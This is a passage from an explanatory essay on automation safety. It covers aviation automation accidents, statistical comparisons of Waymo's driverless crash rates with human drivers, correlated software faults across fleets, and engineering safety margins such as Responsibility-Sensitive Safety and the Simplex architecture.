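
The Dutch investigators blamed a combination of causes. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary, air traffic control had brought the aircraft in high and close to the runway. An aircraft that is too high needs little power, which probably made the idling engines less noticeable. The crew were still working through the landing checklist below 1,000 feet, although the airline's rules required them to break off the approach if they had not finished it by then. They then failed to watch their speed and carried out the stall recovery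 incorrectly.

A week after the crash, Boeing sent a notice to every airline that flew the 737. The Dutch Safety Board complained that pilots should have had the relevant information in 2004. Telling them then would have left the autothrottle unchanged and relied on the crew to make the missing comparison.

### Qantas flight 72, 2008

On 7 October 2008, four months before the Amsterdam crash, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when it suddenly pitched down. The movement threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, but nobody died. The plane was an Airbus A330, and its designers had tried much harder to prevent such a failure than the designers of the aircraft that crashed at Amsterdam.

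The angle of attack is the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. A wing stalls if this angle gets too large, so a fly-by-wire aircraft's computers need to know it accurately. The A330 had three units supplying it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes how the flight-control computers combined their values in *In-flight upset* (2011):

1. If all three values agreed, the computers used the average of the first and second.
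2. If the first or second differed significantly from the other two, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds.

This worked very well against isolated false values. But on flight 72, the first unit started sending repeated spikes and marked them as valid. Two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart, so the second arrived just as the computers stopped using the stored value. The computers responded to the false angle by pushing the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

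The unit probably produced many of the spikes by labelling the value of one quantity as another. The ATSB could not establish what had started the fault. The faulty unit had been producing errors for two minutes before the pitch-down, while the other two units worked normally throughout.

The faulty unit explains the false reading, but not what the computers did with it. They also had two good values, and a layperson would have trusted two steady instruments over a third that kept jumping about. Nobody had programmed the computers to recognise a unit that repeatedly misbehaved. The three conditions are therefore met, although preventing the error would have taken much less than common sense. If the computers had always used the middle of the three values, a single bad unit could never have pulled the result outside the range of the two good ones, however its spikes were timed. That method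 may have had drawbacks.

The engineers had followed the usual rules. They had provided three independent sources and compared them, and the design had been through peer reviews, a safety assessment, tests and simulations. None of these revealed the problem, which the ATSB called a "design limitation". The ATSB judged that the harm fitted the rating "hazardous" rather than "catastrophic", and that one such event in over 28 million flight hours was within the rate the certification rules accept for hazardous events.

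Airbus first gave crews a procedure for handling the same fault, then redesigned how the computers process the angle of attack. The manufacturer improved the unit's self-test. The ATSB also called for research into how engineers evaluate their designs, because a thorough process meant to find such errors had missed one. Seat belts would also have prevented many injuries, since at least 60 seated passengers had theirs unfastened.

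### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

The 737 MAX was a new version of an old aircraft, and Boeing wanted it to handle like its predecessors. AirlineRatings explains that a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) was supposed to ensure this when the nose was pointing too high. MCAS extended an existing system for adjusting the aircraft's trim, and it moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack rose too far.

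MCAS took the angle from a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. Bellamy (2019), summarising the Indonesian investigators' final report for Aviation Today, says the sensor on Lion Air flight 610 was misaligned. After the aircraft took off from Jakarta on 29 October 2018, the sensor indicated that the nose was much too high, and MCAS pushed it down.

The pilots used the trim switches on their control columns to bring the nose back up, which interrupted MCAS but also reset it. A few seconds later, the sensor still showed too large an angle, so MCAS pushed the nose down again. This could repeat for as long as the false reading lasted, because the program had no limit on activations and did not treat the pilots' repeated corrections as a sign that the sensor might be wrong.

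The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 181 passengers and eight crew, according to World of Aviation. Five months later, a similar malfunction caused a MAX to crash in Ethiopia, killing all 157 people on board, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Regulators grounded the whole fleet only after the second crash.

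Boeing also wrongly assumed, following guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, that pilots would respond to a change in flight conditions within three seconds. The Lion Air crew took longer, and they did not understand what was happening or know how to stop it. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* quotes the investigators' conclusion that the assumptions about the crew's response, combined with the repeated activations, were "incorrect and inconsistent" with the hazard rating Boeing had used.

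That rating was "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic" and so requires less protection in the design. "Major" might have been reasonable for one false activation that an alert crew promptly corrected, but Boeing had not looked at repeated ones.

The crashes meet the three conditions. The second sensor could have contradicted the first, and the pilots kept moving the nose up. Most people would infer that the pilots wanted it up, probably for a good reason. But the engineering explanation is strongest here, because a misaligned sensor is an ordinary fault and the design let the sensor directly control the aircraft's tail.

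The Indonesian investigators made 89 findings and, as Bellamy points out, did not attribute the crash to one cause alone. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) interprets their report as treating Boeing as the catalyst for a disaster that also required other failures, including in the airline's maintenance and training, the crew's handling of the emergency and the regulator's oversight.

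According to Arkansas Online (2019), Boeing's fixes covered the crew manuals, pilot training and how the aircraft uses its sensors. The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both sensors and does not activate if they disagree. It acts once instead of repeatedly, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column.

### Missing knowledge or a broken rule?

All four cases fit both explanations:

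| Case | What any person would have seen | What an engineer could have required |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw | An aircraft with its nose wheels and right wheels on the runway has landed | Lock conditions that cover every approved way of landing, and an override |
| Amsterdam | An aircraft cannot be below the runway and at 1,950 feet | A comparison between the two altimeters |
| Qantas 72 | Two steady instruments are more believable than one that keeps jumping | Tests with repeated faults as well as single ones |
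| 737 MAX | Pilots who keep raising the nose probably have a reason | No dangerous movement on the word of one sensor, and a hazard rating that allows for confused pilots |

Investigators mostly gave the engineering explanation, though they also criticized crews, airlines and regulators. They and the manufacturers proposed changing the logic, adding checks, improving manuals and increasing training. None proposed a controller that could judge whether its readings made sense.

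This doesn't settle the matter, because hindsight favors the engineering explanation as much as the other one. After any accident, somebody can name a check that would have prevented it. A fairer test is whether engineers already accepted the rule behind that check and had a reason to apply it. For the MAX they plainly did, since protection against single failures is one of the oldest principles in aircraft design. The Amsterdam case is nearly as clear, because Boeing's 2004 warning shows that the company knew what a faulty altimeter could do to an approach.

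The Warsaw case is more doubtful. Landing on one main wheel first is a normal technique in a crosswind, and the manual recommended extra speed in windshear, so the designers could have foreseen the combination. But the strict lock also prevented the spoilers or reversers from opening in the air. A looser condition for releasing it would have increased that risk, and a controller that used its own judgement about when to release it would also have carried some risk.

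In the case of flight 72, the engineers had broken no recognised rule. Flight 72 is the only one of the four cases that clearly involved a situation nobody had foreseen, so it is the best evidence from aviation for the long tail. The fault that started it had appeared three times in 128 million hours of operation. It is also the only case in which nobody died, partly because the aircraft was seven miles up and had plenty of height to lose.

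The two explanations are more similar than they seem. A designer who programs a comparison between altimeters is writing in, ahead of time, the ordinary knowledge that an aircraft has only one height. The disagreement is over whether designers can write down enough such knowledge before the accidents happen. They have a much better chance with an autopilot, which has a few dozen inputs, than with a car on a city street.

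Designers must also decide what the system does when a check finds a disagreement. MCAS can simply stay off, because the pilots can fly without it. Other functions have to hand the aircraft back to the pilots. This happened on Air France flight 447, a few months after the Amsterdam crash, and the crew lost control. The four cases here were chosen because they went wrong, so they don't show how often fixed programs succeed. Such programs routinely succeed in automatic landings and in systems that keep aircraft from flying into the ground.

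### The A320 recall of 2025

A much larger recall concerned a fault that had little to do with common sense. On 30 October 2025, an A320 on JetBlue flight 1230 from Cancún to Newark pitched down while cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of the NTSB's investigations, records that the plane lost about 100 feet of altitude and that 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries. The aircraft diverted to Tampa.

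The pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice by the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau. The pitch-down probably happened as control passed from one elevator aileron computer (ELAC) to the other. These computers turn commands from the pilots or the autopilot into movements of the control surfaces on the tail and wings.

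Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November that intense solar radiation might corrupt data the flight controls depend on. Energetic particles can make a stored value wrong by changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Airbus warned airlines in its *Alert Operators Transmission A27N022-25* (2025) that, in the worst case, the elevator could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure.

Airlines had to correct each affected aircraft before its next passenger flight. For most, that meant reinstalling the previous version of the ELAC software, for which Airbus allowed three hours. About 6,000 aircraft were potentially affected, and Airbus said in December that fewer than 100 still needed the change.

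The three conditions do not fit this case, although here too a computer pushed the nose down for no sensible reason. On the current explanation, one of the computer's stored values was damaged, and it lacked no fact about flying, weather or people. Protecting its data from radiation was already part of its task. Even a person with excellent common sense could not have known which stored digit had changed. The closest parallel is the faulty chip behind the missile alert of June 1980.

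Flight 72 differs from the JetBlue flight in how the automation responded to the fault. The ATSB also considered a high-energy particle as a possible trigger for the flight 72 fault, but found too little evidence to decide. Whatever the trigger, the A330's flight-control computers were receiving good values from two other units and acted on the bad one. On the JetBlue flight, the suspected corruption was in a computer that moves the control surfaces. The rest of the automation then responded reasonably, as the autopilot stayed engaged and brought the nose back up.

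The vulnerability depended on the software as well as the hardware. Only the ELAC B computer running software version L104 was vulnerable, and earlier versions on the same model were not. In a notice about its revised order of July 2026, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency describes the problem as a "susceptibility introduced by a software update" (EASA, 2026). Airbus's alert lists that update as supporting a programme named "Safety Beyond Standard". The update, intended as an improvement, had apparently removed some protection that the older version had, much as Waymo's release of August 2025 had disrupted its school-bus rule.

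The NTSB says it is still investigating and calls the software design a possible contributing factor, so the explanation could change. The JetBlue case would look much more like Qantas flight 72 if investigators found that the second computer had good data but accepted a corrupted value from the first without checking it against that data.

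## Do these failures make driverless cars more dangerous than human drivers?

Crash investigations and recalls cover only cases where something went wrong, so they cannot show how often a car drives without harming anyone. Researchers measure safety by dividing crashes by miles driven and comparing the result with the rate for human drivers in the same places. In the two sets of data that allow this comparison for Waymo, its cars have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers on city streets. Neither set provides much evidence yet about freeways, deaths or any other company's cars.

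### The Insurance Institute's count

The more independent data come from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) used the crash reports that NHTSA has required from operators of automated vehicles since 2021.

The main difficulty in comparing driverless cars with human drivers was deciding which crashes to count. Until June 2025, driverless car companies had to report any physical contact, and one report describes a car that scraped its underside while turning into a parking lot. Human drivers do not call the police about a scrape like that. They also leave about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes unreported, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

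The researchers started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed duplicates, which left 977 incidents. They then excluded incidents that happened on private property, involved a person driving, or were not really crashes. For each of the remaining 736, they read the company's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company's fame. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed any disagreements. They answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept both groups, which made up 22 percent of the 736.

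Waymo cars with no human driver had 64 police-reported crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles in the same urban areas and years, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, and its rate of injury crashes was 81 percent lower.

A rough confidence interval shows how much of this could be luck. If crashes happen independently of one another, a count typically varies by about its own square root, which for 64 is 8. A 95 percent interval extends about two of those steps either way:

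64 ± 1.96 × 8 ≈ 48 to 80 crashes, or about 0.96 to 1.60 per million miles

Dividing that by 4.06 gives 24 to 39 percent of the human rate. Teoh and colleagues used a slightly better method and got 25 to 40 percent. The human count, about 900,000 crashes, is so large that it adds almost no uncertainty.

The interval accounts for chance but not for mistakes in reading the crash descriptions, which the companies write themselves. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to classify a larger set of the same reports. Among crashes whose form named a police agency, the model judged 46 percent too minor to report because the description didn't mention the police. Human readers may have made similar mistakes. In the IIHS study, 16 percent of the crashes judged unreportable had some police involvement. If that share holds for Waymo's driverless cars and all of those crashes should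 have counted, the total would rise from 64 to about 113, and Waymo's rate would still be 44 percent below the human rate.

Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but that figure comes from two crashes in about half a million miles, and one fewer crash would have made the rate 48 percent lower than the human rate. San Francisco's figure comes from 25 crashes, so the true reduction could plausibly be from about 4 to 56 percent. The human rate there covers a region that includes Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city, which probably biases the comparison against Waymo.

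### Waymo's own count

Waymo compares its cars with human drivers over 271.3 million driverless miles to the end of June 2026. It publishes the reductions and the number of crashes avoided, from which anyone can work out the counts. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, it reports a 94.8 percent reduction and "55 fewer" crashes:

expected − observed = 55, and observed = 0.052 × expected

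so expected = 55 / 0.948 ≈ 58, and observed ≈ 3

The same calculation works for the other outcomes. The ranges below treat the human rate as exact.

| Outcome | Expected at the human rate | Waymo's crashes | Reduction | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

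Waymo's three serious crashes are enough to show that its serious-crash rate is well below the human benchmark, because a fleet crashing at the benchmark rate would be expected to have 58 and would almost never have as few as three. But they are far too few to compare cities or software versions. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes when about 1.9 were expected, but a fleet no better than human drivers would also have had none about 15 percent of the time. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for one.

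The count of three may also be incomplete. Waymo (2026) reported 47 fewer serious crashes through the end of March, a 94 percent reduction, which again implies about 50 expected and three observed. The cars then drove about 50 million more miles without adding to the count. That may reflect good driving or late police reports, since Waymo takes the severity of these injuries from the reports and marks a case "unknown" if its report has not arrived by publication. If five more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would fall from 95 to 86 percent.

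### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

To estimate how often human drivers crash, Waymo uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties it serves, including only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It divides the number of *vehicles* in crashes, rather than the number of crashes, by miles driven. This matters because a crash between two human drivers involves two of the vehicles whose miles are in the total, while a crash between a Waymo and a human driver usually involves only one Waymo. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so counting crashes instead would make human drivers look almost twice as safe as they are.

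Waymo then makes two corrections. It divides the police figure for injury crashes by 0.68, because NHTSA estimates that people never report 32 percent of them. It also gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, using map cells of about half a square mile. Taxi passengers tend to go to dense areas, where human drivers crash more often. This second correction, which Waymo introduced in October 2024, raised the benchmark by 29 percent for injury crashes and 18 percent for airbag crashes (Waymo, 2025).

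Both corrections seem reasonable, but they make Waymo look better. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to about 700, and the reduction would fall from 82 to 74 percent. Removing the neighbourhood weighting too would leave about 540 expected crashes and a reduction of about 66 percent.

The two benchmarks differ much more than these corrections suggest. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in San Francisco is 6.71 injuries per million miles, while the IIHS study's is 1.27. Most of the difference presumably comes from comparing a dense city with a whole region. Waymo's own rate across all its cities, 0.67, would still be 55 percent below the IIHS human rate of 1.49. That comparison is biased against Waymo, whose figure includes injuries nobody reported to the police.

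The direction of the result is therefore much more certain than its size. In September 2026, Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injuries. That number is an estimate that would be about 360 without the two corrections.

The airbag figure is probably the most trustworthy of the three. It doesn't depend on a correction for unreported crashes, it comes from 80 crashes rather than three, and whether an airbag deployed is clear-cut.

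### Objections to the comparison

Zipper (2026) collected most of the objections in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, six months before the IIHS study appeared. Henry Liu, who directs a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had not seen any unbiased, transparent analysis, and that Waymo controls what it shares. Waymo replied that it publishes its crash and location data.

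The IIHS study resolves much of this, because its researchers did their own counting and used their own human benchmark. They still relied on Waymo's mileage figures, but Waymo would have had to overstate its mileage about threefold for a 68 percent reduction to appear where none existed. Two of the researchers, Teoh and Kidd, had earlier helped Waymo staff write a checklist for studies of this kind.

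Liu also objected that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with limits of 35 mph or less. In the IIHS study, 48 percent of Waymo's crashes happened where the limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 percent of human drivers' crashes. Lower speeds make injuries less severe, so some of the reduction in injuries may come from the roads rather than the driving. But busy city streets also produce more crashes per mile. Waymo's neighbourhood weighting partly corrects for these differences, but neither analysis adjusts for the time of day. The cities compared also get hardly any snow.

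#### Which human drivers?

The benchmark includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. This is a sensible comparison for someone deciding whether to allow driverless taxis, because those drivers are on the road. It does not show that Waymo's cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. Nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people in the same way, because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Teoh and colleagues also point out that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a fleet "safe".

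The benchmark also includes old cars without modern safety equipment, but this seems to matter less. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86 percent fewer claims for property damage and 90 percent fewer for injuries. Compared with the whole driving population, it had 88 and 92 percent fewer.

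Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* argues for comparing driverless taxis with professional drivers, whom they would mostly replace. The group calculates that New York's for-hire vehicles are 14 times safer than the city's average driver. Waymo had 67 percent fewer injury crashes per mile than those vehicles, but 1.5 times their rate of crashes that killed or seriously injured someone.

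The second figure means very little. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a crash that makes up a third of the statistical case, which implies that the case consists of three crashes. In that crash, a person driving a Tesla at 98 mph hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco, and one of those cars bumped an empty, stationary Waymo. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from about a third of the New York rate to more than four times that rate. Kelly McGuinness, a co-author of the report, told Gothamist that claims for Waymo's safety are thin "because they just haven't driven enough". The same objection applies to her report's finding about serious crashes. Professional drivers are still a fair benchmark for a taxi company, but Waymo says that public data on those drivers' crashes and miles are lacking.

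#### Empty cars and remote staff

A driverless taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside who could be hurt. Of Waymo's 64 crashes in the IIHS study, 31 involved an empty car. Jang found that someone was hurt in 28 percent of driverless crashes above a set level of severity, compared with 66 percent of similar crashes between human drivers. When Jang left out the empty cars, the driverless figure rose to 44 percent, so empty cars accounted for about 42 percent of the gap.

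This weakens the injury figures but not the airbag figures, because a Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. It also doesn't explain the 68 percent reduction in crashes of all kinds. Exposing fewer people to crashes benefits the public, unless driverless taxis also add traffic. Their effect on the number of crashes depends on what travel they replace. If each mile replaced a mile of human driving, crashes would not increase, but taxis that only took passengers from trains would add crashes from the first mile. Waymo's argument that the taxis would have to increase total driving by more than 80 percent to cause a net rise in crashes therefore relies on the wrong calculation.

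The crash figures also reflect help from remote staff, so they do not measure the software alone. Cummings argues that a company cannot show its car is safe without disclosing how much "human babysitting" it gets. Waymo replied to Zipper that the inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance and found that it followed industry best practice. That finding does not show how often the cars need help or what would happen without it.

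The combined record of software and staff is the right one for a pedestrian who wants to know how often the taxis hit people. Koopman's caution about hybrids of computer and human driver still applies when judging the software alone.

### Why the recalls and the crash rates can both be right

Waymo's cars drove past school buses and into closed freeway lanes in the same period that they had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Both can be true, partly because the crash comparison excludes freeways, where Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a separate comparison. Its safety figures therefore don't cover the entries into closed lanes that led to California's ban.

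The comparison also counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo. This rule is fair, because police records treat human drivers the same way. But a car that drives through a work zone without hitting anyone adds miles and no crashes, which slightly improves Waymo's rate. Blocking an ambulance does not count as a crash either, even if the patient dies because of the delay.

A crash that killed several people might hardly change the figures. If a Waymo had killed three road workers on a surface street in November, their deaths would have counted as one serious crash, raising the count from three to four and lowering the reduction from 95 to 93 percent. The same crash on a freeway would not have appeared in the comparison.

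The recall record has the opposite weakness, since it lists errors but not successes. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) treats incident reports as a way to notice safety problems, and studies that account for miles driven as better evidence for comparisons. Regulators need both, because a car's behaviour can be dangerous long before it causes enough crashes to affect the crash rate.

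The types of crash that Waymo avoids also help explain the contrast. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they had 15. They had two single-vehicle injury crashes, against an expected 72, and seven injury crashes with pedestrians, against an expected 93. Much of this improvement probably comes from paying constant attention, keeping to the speed limit and never driving drunk, none of which requires the common sense to understand why a police officer is weaving across the road.

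Among the large crash categories, rear-end collisions show the smallest improvement. Waymo had 88 with injuries, compared with 169 expected. The Waymo is usually the car in front. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes from mid-August 2025 to mid-March 2026 and found that another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind in 48. Jang, who covered all operators, found that in the more severe rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal.

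A car that brakes for no good reason is more likely to be hit from behind, and the driver behind may get the blame. But Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into Waymo's cars 40 percent less often per mile than they ran into one another, although with only 13 crashes the true figure could be anywhere from 65 percent lower to 3 percent higher. Needless braking may well cause some crashes, but apparently not enough to outweigh the cars' other advantages.

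The result resembles the invented example of a machine that handles new situations worse than people do but crashes less overall. There is now good evidence that one company's cars crash less than human drivers on city streets. It isn't known whether they handle new situations worse, because nobody has published how often human drivers enter closed lanes or pass school buses per mile.

### One fault in thousands of cars

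These comparisons rely on past data and on the assumption that crashes happen independently. That assumption may not hold for cars that all run the same software, a problem engineers call correlated error.

Two fleets could have the same average crash rate, 100 serious crashes in 1,000 days. In the first fleet, the crashes happen independently, about one every ten days. In the second, a bad update or an unusual event causes all 100 on a single day, and there are none on the other 999. After 500 days, the first fleet has had about 50 crashes, while the second has had none unless its bad day has already come. More miles of ordinary driving therefore reveal a lot about the first fleet's crash rate but very little about the second's.

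Smaller clusters also make the statistics less certain. If the 64 crashes in the IIHS study had come in groups of four with a shared cause, they would amount to 16 independent events, and the confidence interval would be about twice as wide. There is no sign that the crashes were grouped this way. In the clearest known case of a shared fault causing crashes at Waymo, two cars hit the same towed pickup in 2023.

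Shared faults that cause trouble without crashes are easier to find. When the San Francisco power cut of 20 December 2025 put out the traffic lights, Waymo's stalled cars jammed major junctions. Human drivers faced the same dark signals but did not all respond in the same way. The school-bus fault spread through the fleet in a software release, and a more dangerous fault could spread the same way. Koopman warned Zipper that a faulty update could suddenly turn a car with a good record into a "death machine". He thinks companies should restart their mileage count after each major update. Trent Victor, Waymo's director of safety research, replied that every major update goes through rigorous testing and a readiness review.

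Restarting the count would be less of a burden for a large fleet than it sounds. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. That distance would produce about 15 injury crashes at the benchmark rate and about three at Waymo's usual rate. If an update made the cars as crash-prone as human drivers in everyday traffic, the company should notice within a week or two. But a fault that appears only in a flood or a power cut could stay hidden for months. Crash counts would also miss a fault like the one involving school buses, which caused no collisions.

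Waymo estimates that its fleet has one fewer serious crash every eight days than human drivers would, or about 46 fewer a year. A fault shared by the whole fleet would therefore have to cause about 46 additional serious crashes every year to cancel out the benefit. If those all happened on one day, about one in every hundred of Waymo's 4,488 cars would have to be in a crash that seriously injured or killed someone. Nothing close to this has happened, but the fleet's good record on ordinary days is weak evidence that it can't happen. A shared fault can be easier to repair than human errors such as drunk driving, since one software update can correct every car.

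### Other fleets and other cities

Among US operators, only Waymo publishes enough data to be judged this way. The law requires companies to report crashes but not miles, and the others don't fully report their driverless miles. Teoh and colleagues found 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise vehicles and 10 involving those of Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, but could not calculate a crash rate for either. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper that the data on the Zoox and Tesla services were not enough to support any conclusion.

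Jang compared the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path each make up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The comparison cannot show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than people do, and Waymo dominates the data. When Jang left Waymo out, the estimate for rear-end crashes stayed about the same, but its uncertainty range became very wide.

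The limited evidence on Cruise suggests that fleets differ. In the IIHS study, researchers judged that the automated car was, or may have been, the main contributor in 9 of Cruise's 41 reportable driverless crashes, compared with 10 of Waymo's 64. The numbers are small, and the companies drove in different places. But a regulator who approved Cruise's cars based on Waymo's record would have had no evidence about how Cruise's cars behave after hitting someone. The same is true of Tesla's cars, which use different sensors and software.

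Even Waymo's own results may not hold everywhere it operates. Its comparison covers five metropolitan areas, but its taxis carry passengers in 15. The results from Atlanta are encouraging, with injury crashes 87 percent below the benchmark over the first 8.6 million miles. The other ten areas have no published comparison yet, and some of them may have harsher winters than the first five.

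## Can engineering margins do the work of common sense?

A lift has no knowledge of buildings, gravity or passengers, but people ride in one without worrying because its designers have limited what can happen when something goes wrong. People trust autopilots for much the same reason. Many safety engineers think driverless cars could earn that trust too, however little their software understands.

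### The case for margins

Brachman, Levesque and Cummings worry about the enormous variety of situations a car can meet. An engineer can reply that the ways a car injures people are much less varied, because nearly all of them are collisions. There may be 100,000 ways to misread a street, but a car that can tell something is ahead and always keeps enough room to stop will not run into it, whichever mistake it has made. Koopman's question about how many kinds of surprise exist then matters much less, because the same stopping distance protects against a great many of them.

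Margins also work when nobody can verify the controller. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, gives the example of a hospital pump that lets patients press a button for more morphine. No engineer can verify a patient in severe pain, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. Human drivers and pilots cannot be verified either, and neither could a machine with common sense, so engineers would want margins around it anyway.

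Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the literature and sorted them into four groups. A lift has examples of all four:

- *Inherently safe design* removes a hazard instead of controlling it. A lift runs on rails in a closed shaft, so it cannot hit a passer-by.
- *Safety reserves* allow for more than the expected strain. The ropes can hold many times the weight of a full lift.
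- *Safe fail* means that a failure leads to a harmless state. If the lift descends too fast, a mechanical device clamps it to its rails.
- *Procedural safeguards* are things people do, such as inspecting the ropes.

Hansson (2006) explains in *Safe Design* why reserves help with surprises. Engineers know some probabilities fairly well, such as how often a tested component fails, but they cannot put a meaningful number on the chance of a failure that nobody has thought of. A reserve protects against both kinds of failure. A bridge designed for twice its maximum load can survive an overweight lorry, weak steel, a flawed theory or a slip in the calculations, and nobody has to predict which of these will occur.

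Hansson imagines a shipbuilder who calculates that a new ship is so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would be a waste of money. Hansson thinks a good engineer would fit them anyway, because the calculation may be wrong. The *Titanic* had lifeboats for only about half the people on board because its watertight compartments seemed to make it unsinkable.

Engineering margins are a good answer to the premise that no designer can foresee everything. But a margin protects only against dangers that use it up. For example, extra strength in a bridge deck does little to protect a driver crossing on the wrong side of the road.

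### How much room a car needs

The best-known attempt to define such a reserve for driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. They start from five rules that they call "common sense":

1. Don't hit anyone from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
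3. Don't take the right of way if others do not give it.
4. Be careful where you cannot see far.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

They then turn the rules into mathematics. For the first, they calculate the smallest safe gap behind another car travelling in the same direction:

safe gap = *vt* + ½*at*² + (*v* + *at*)² / 2*b* − *w*² / 2*c*

Here *v* is the speed of the car behind and *w* is the speed of the car ahead. The car behind takes time *t* to respond, during which it might accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at a rate of at least *b*, while the car ahead brakes at a rate of at most *c*. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

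The first two terms give the distance the car behind covers before it starts to brake. The third is its braking distance from the higher speed it may have reached by then. The last is the distance the car ahead covers as it stops.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second, about 45 mph. The car behind takes half a second to respond, during which it might accelerate at 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The car ahead can brake at 8 m/s².

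20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² + 21.5² / 8 − 20² / 16 = 10 + 0.4 + 57.8 − 25 ≈ 43 metres

At that speed, a car covers 43 metres in a little over two seconds, which is close to the two-second gap that driving instructors teach.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which follows the rule will never hit the car ahead, as long as the assumptions hold. When the gap shrinks to the safe minimum, the car behind still has, by definition, enough room to respond late, brake gently and stop in time. It must then brake at least that soon and that hard until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and it must not set off while the gap is too small. This holds regardless of why the car ahead braked. In traffic, the software calculates a limit for each nearby vehicle and obeys the strictest. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) also gives formal proofs of the distance rules for cars going the same way and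 cars driving towards each other.

As Smith said of programs in general, such a proof shows only that the car matches the model. How well the model matches the road depends on the numbers, and the required gap changes a good deal with them:

| Change to the example | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43 m |
| The car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 48 m |
| The car behind needs one second to respond | 63 m |
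| The car ahead can stop dead | 68 m |
| A wet road halves the braking of both cars | 76 m |

If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² when the rule allowed for only 8, the proof no longer applies. In the worst case, the gap would be 5 metres too short, and the car behind would hit the other at about 6 metres a second, or 14 mph. But that would happen only if the car behind accelerated during its response time and then braked at only 4 m/s². If it held a steady speed during that time and then braked at 8 m/s², it would stop with 28 metres to spare. The reserve for a poor response by the car behind would then have covered the error about the other car's braking, and Hansson says reserves should absorb other kinds of error in this way.

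A car that runs into a stationary lorry stops almost instantly, and the gap of 43 metres does not allow for that. Designers could require 68 metres, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that treating every car ahead as stationary would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set the numbers, which means deciding which unlikely events a driver, human or computer, may ignore.

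### A simple controller behind a complex one

The RSS formula checks a car's behavior without examining how its software produced it. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, had earlier developed Simplex, a general design based on the same principle. Simplex has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a safety monitor that switches control between them.

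Sha explains the idea with a program that sorts a list. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program works but can't prove that a fast one does. They let the fast program rearrange the items, without letting it add, delete or alter any. They then check that the result is in order, which is much easier than sorting. If the fast program gives a wrong answer or takes too long, the slow one sorts the list instead. The list always ends up sorted, even if the fast program is full of mistakes.

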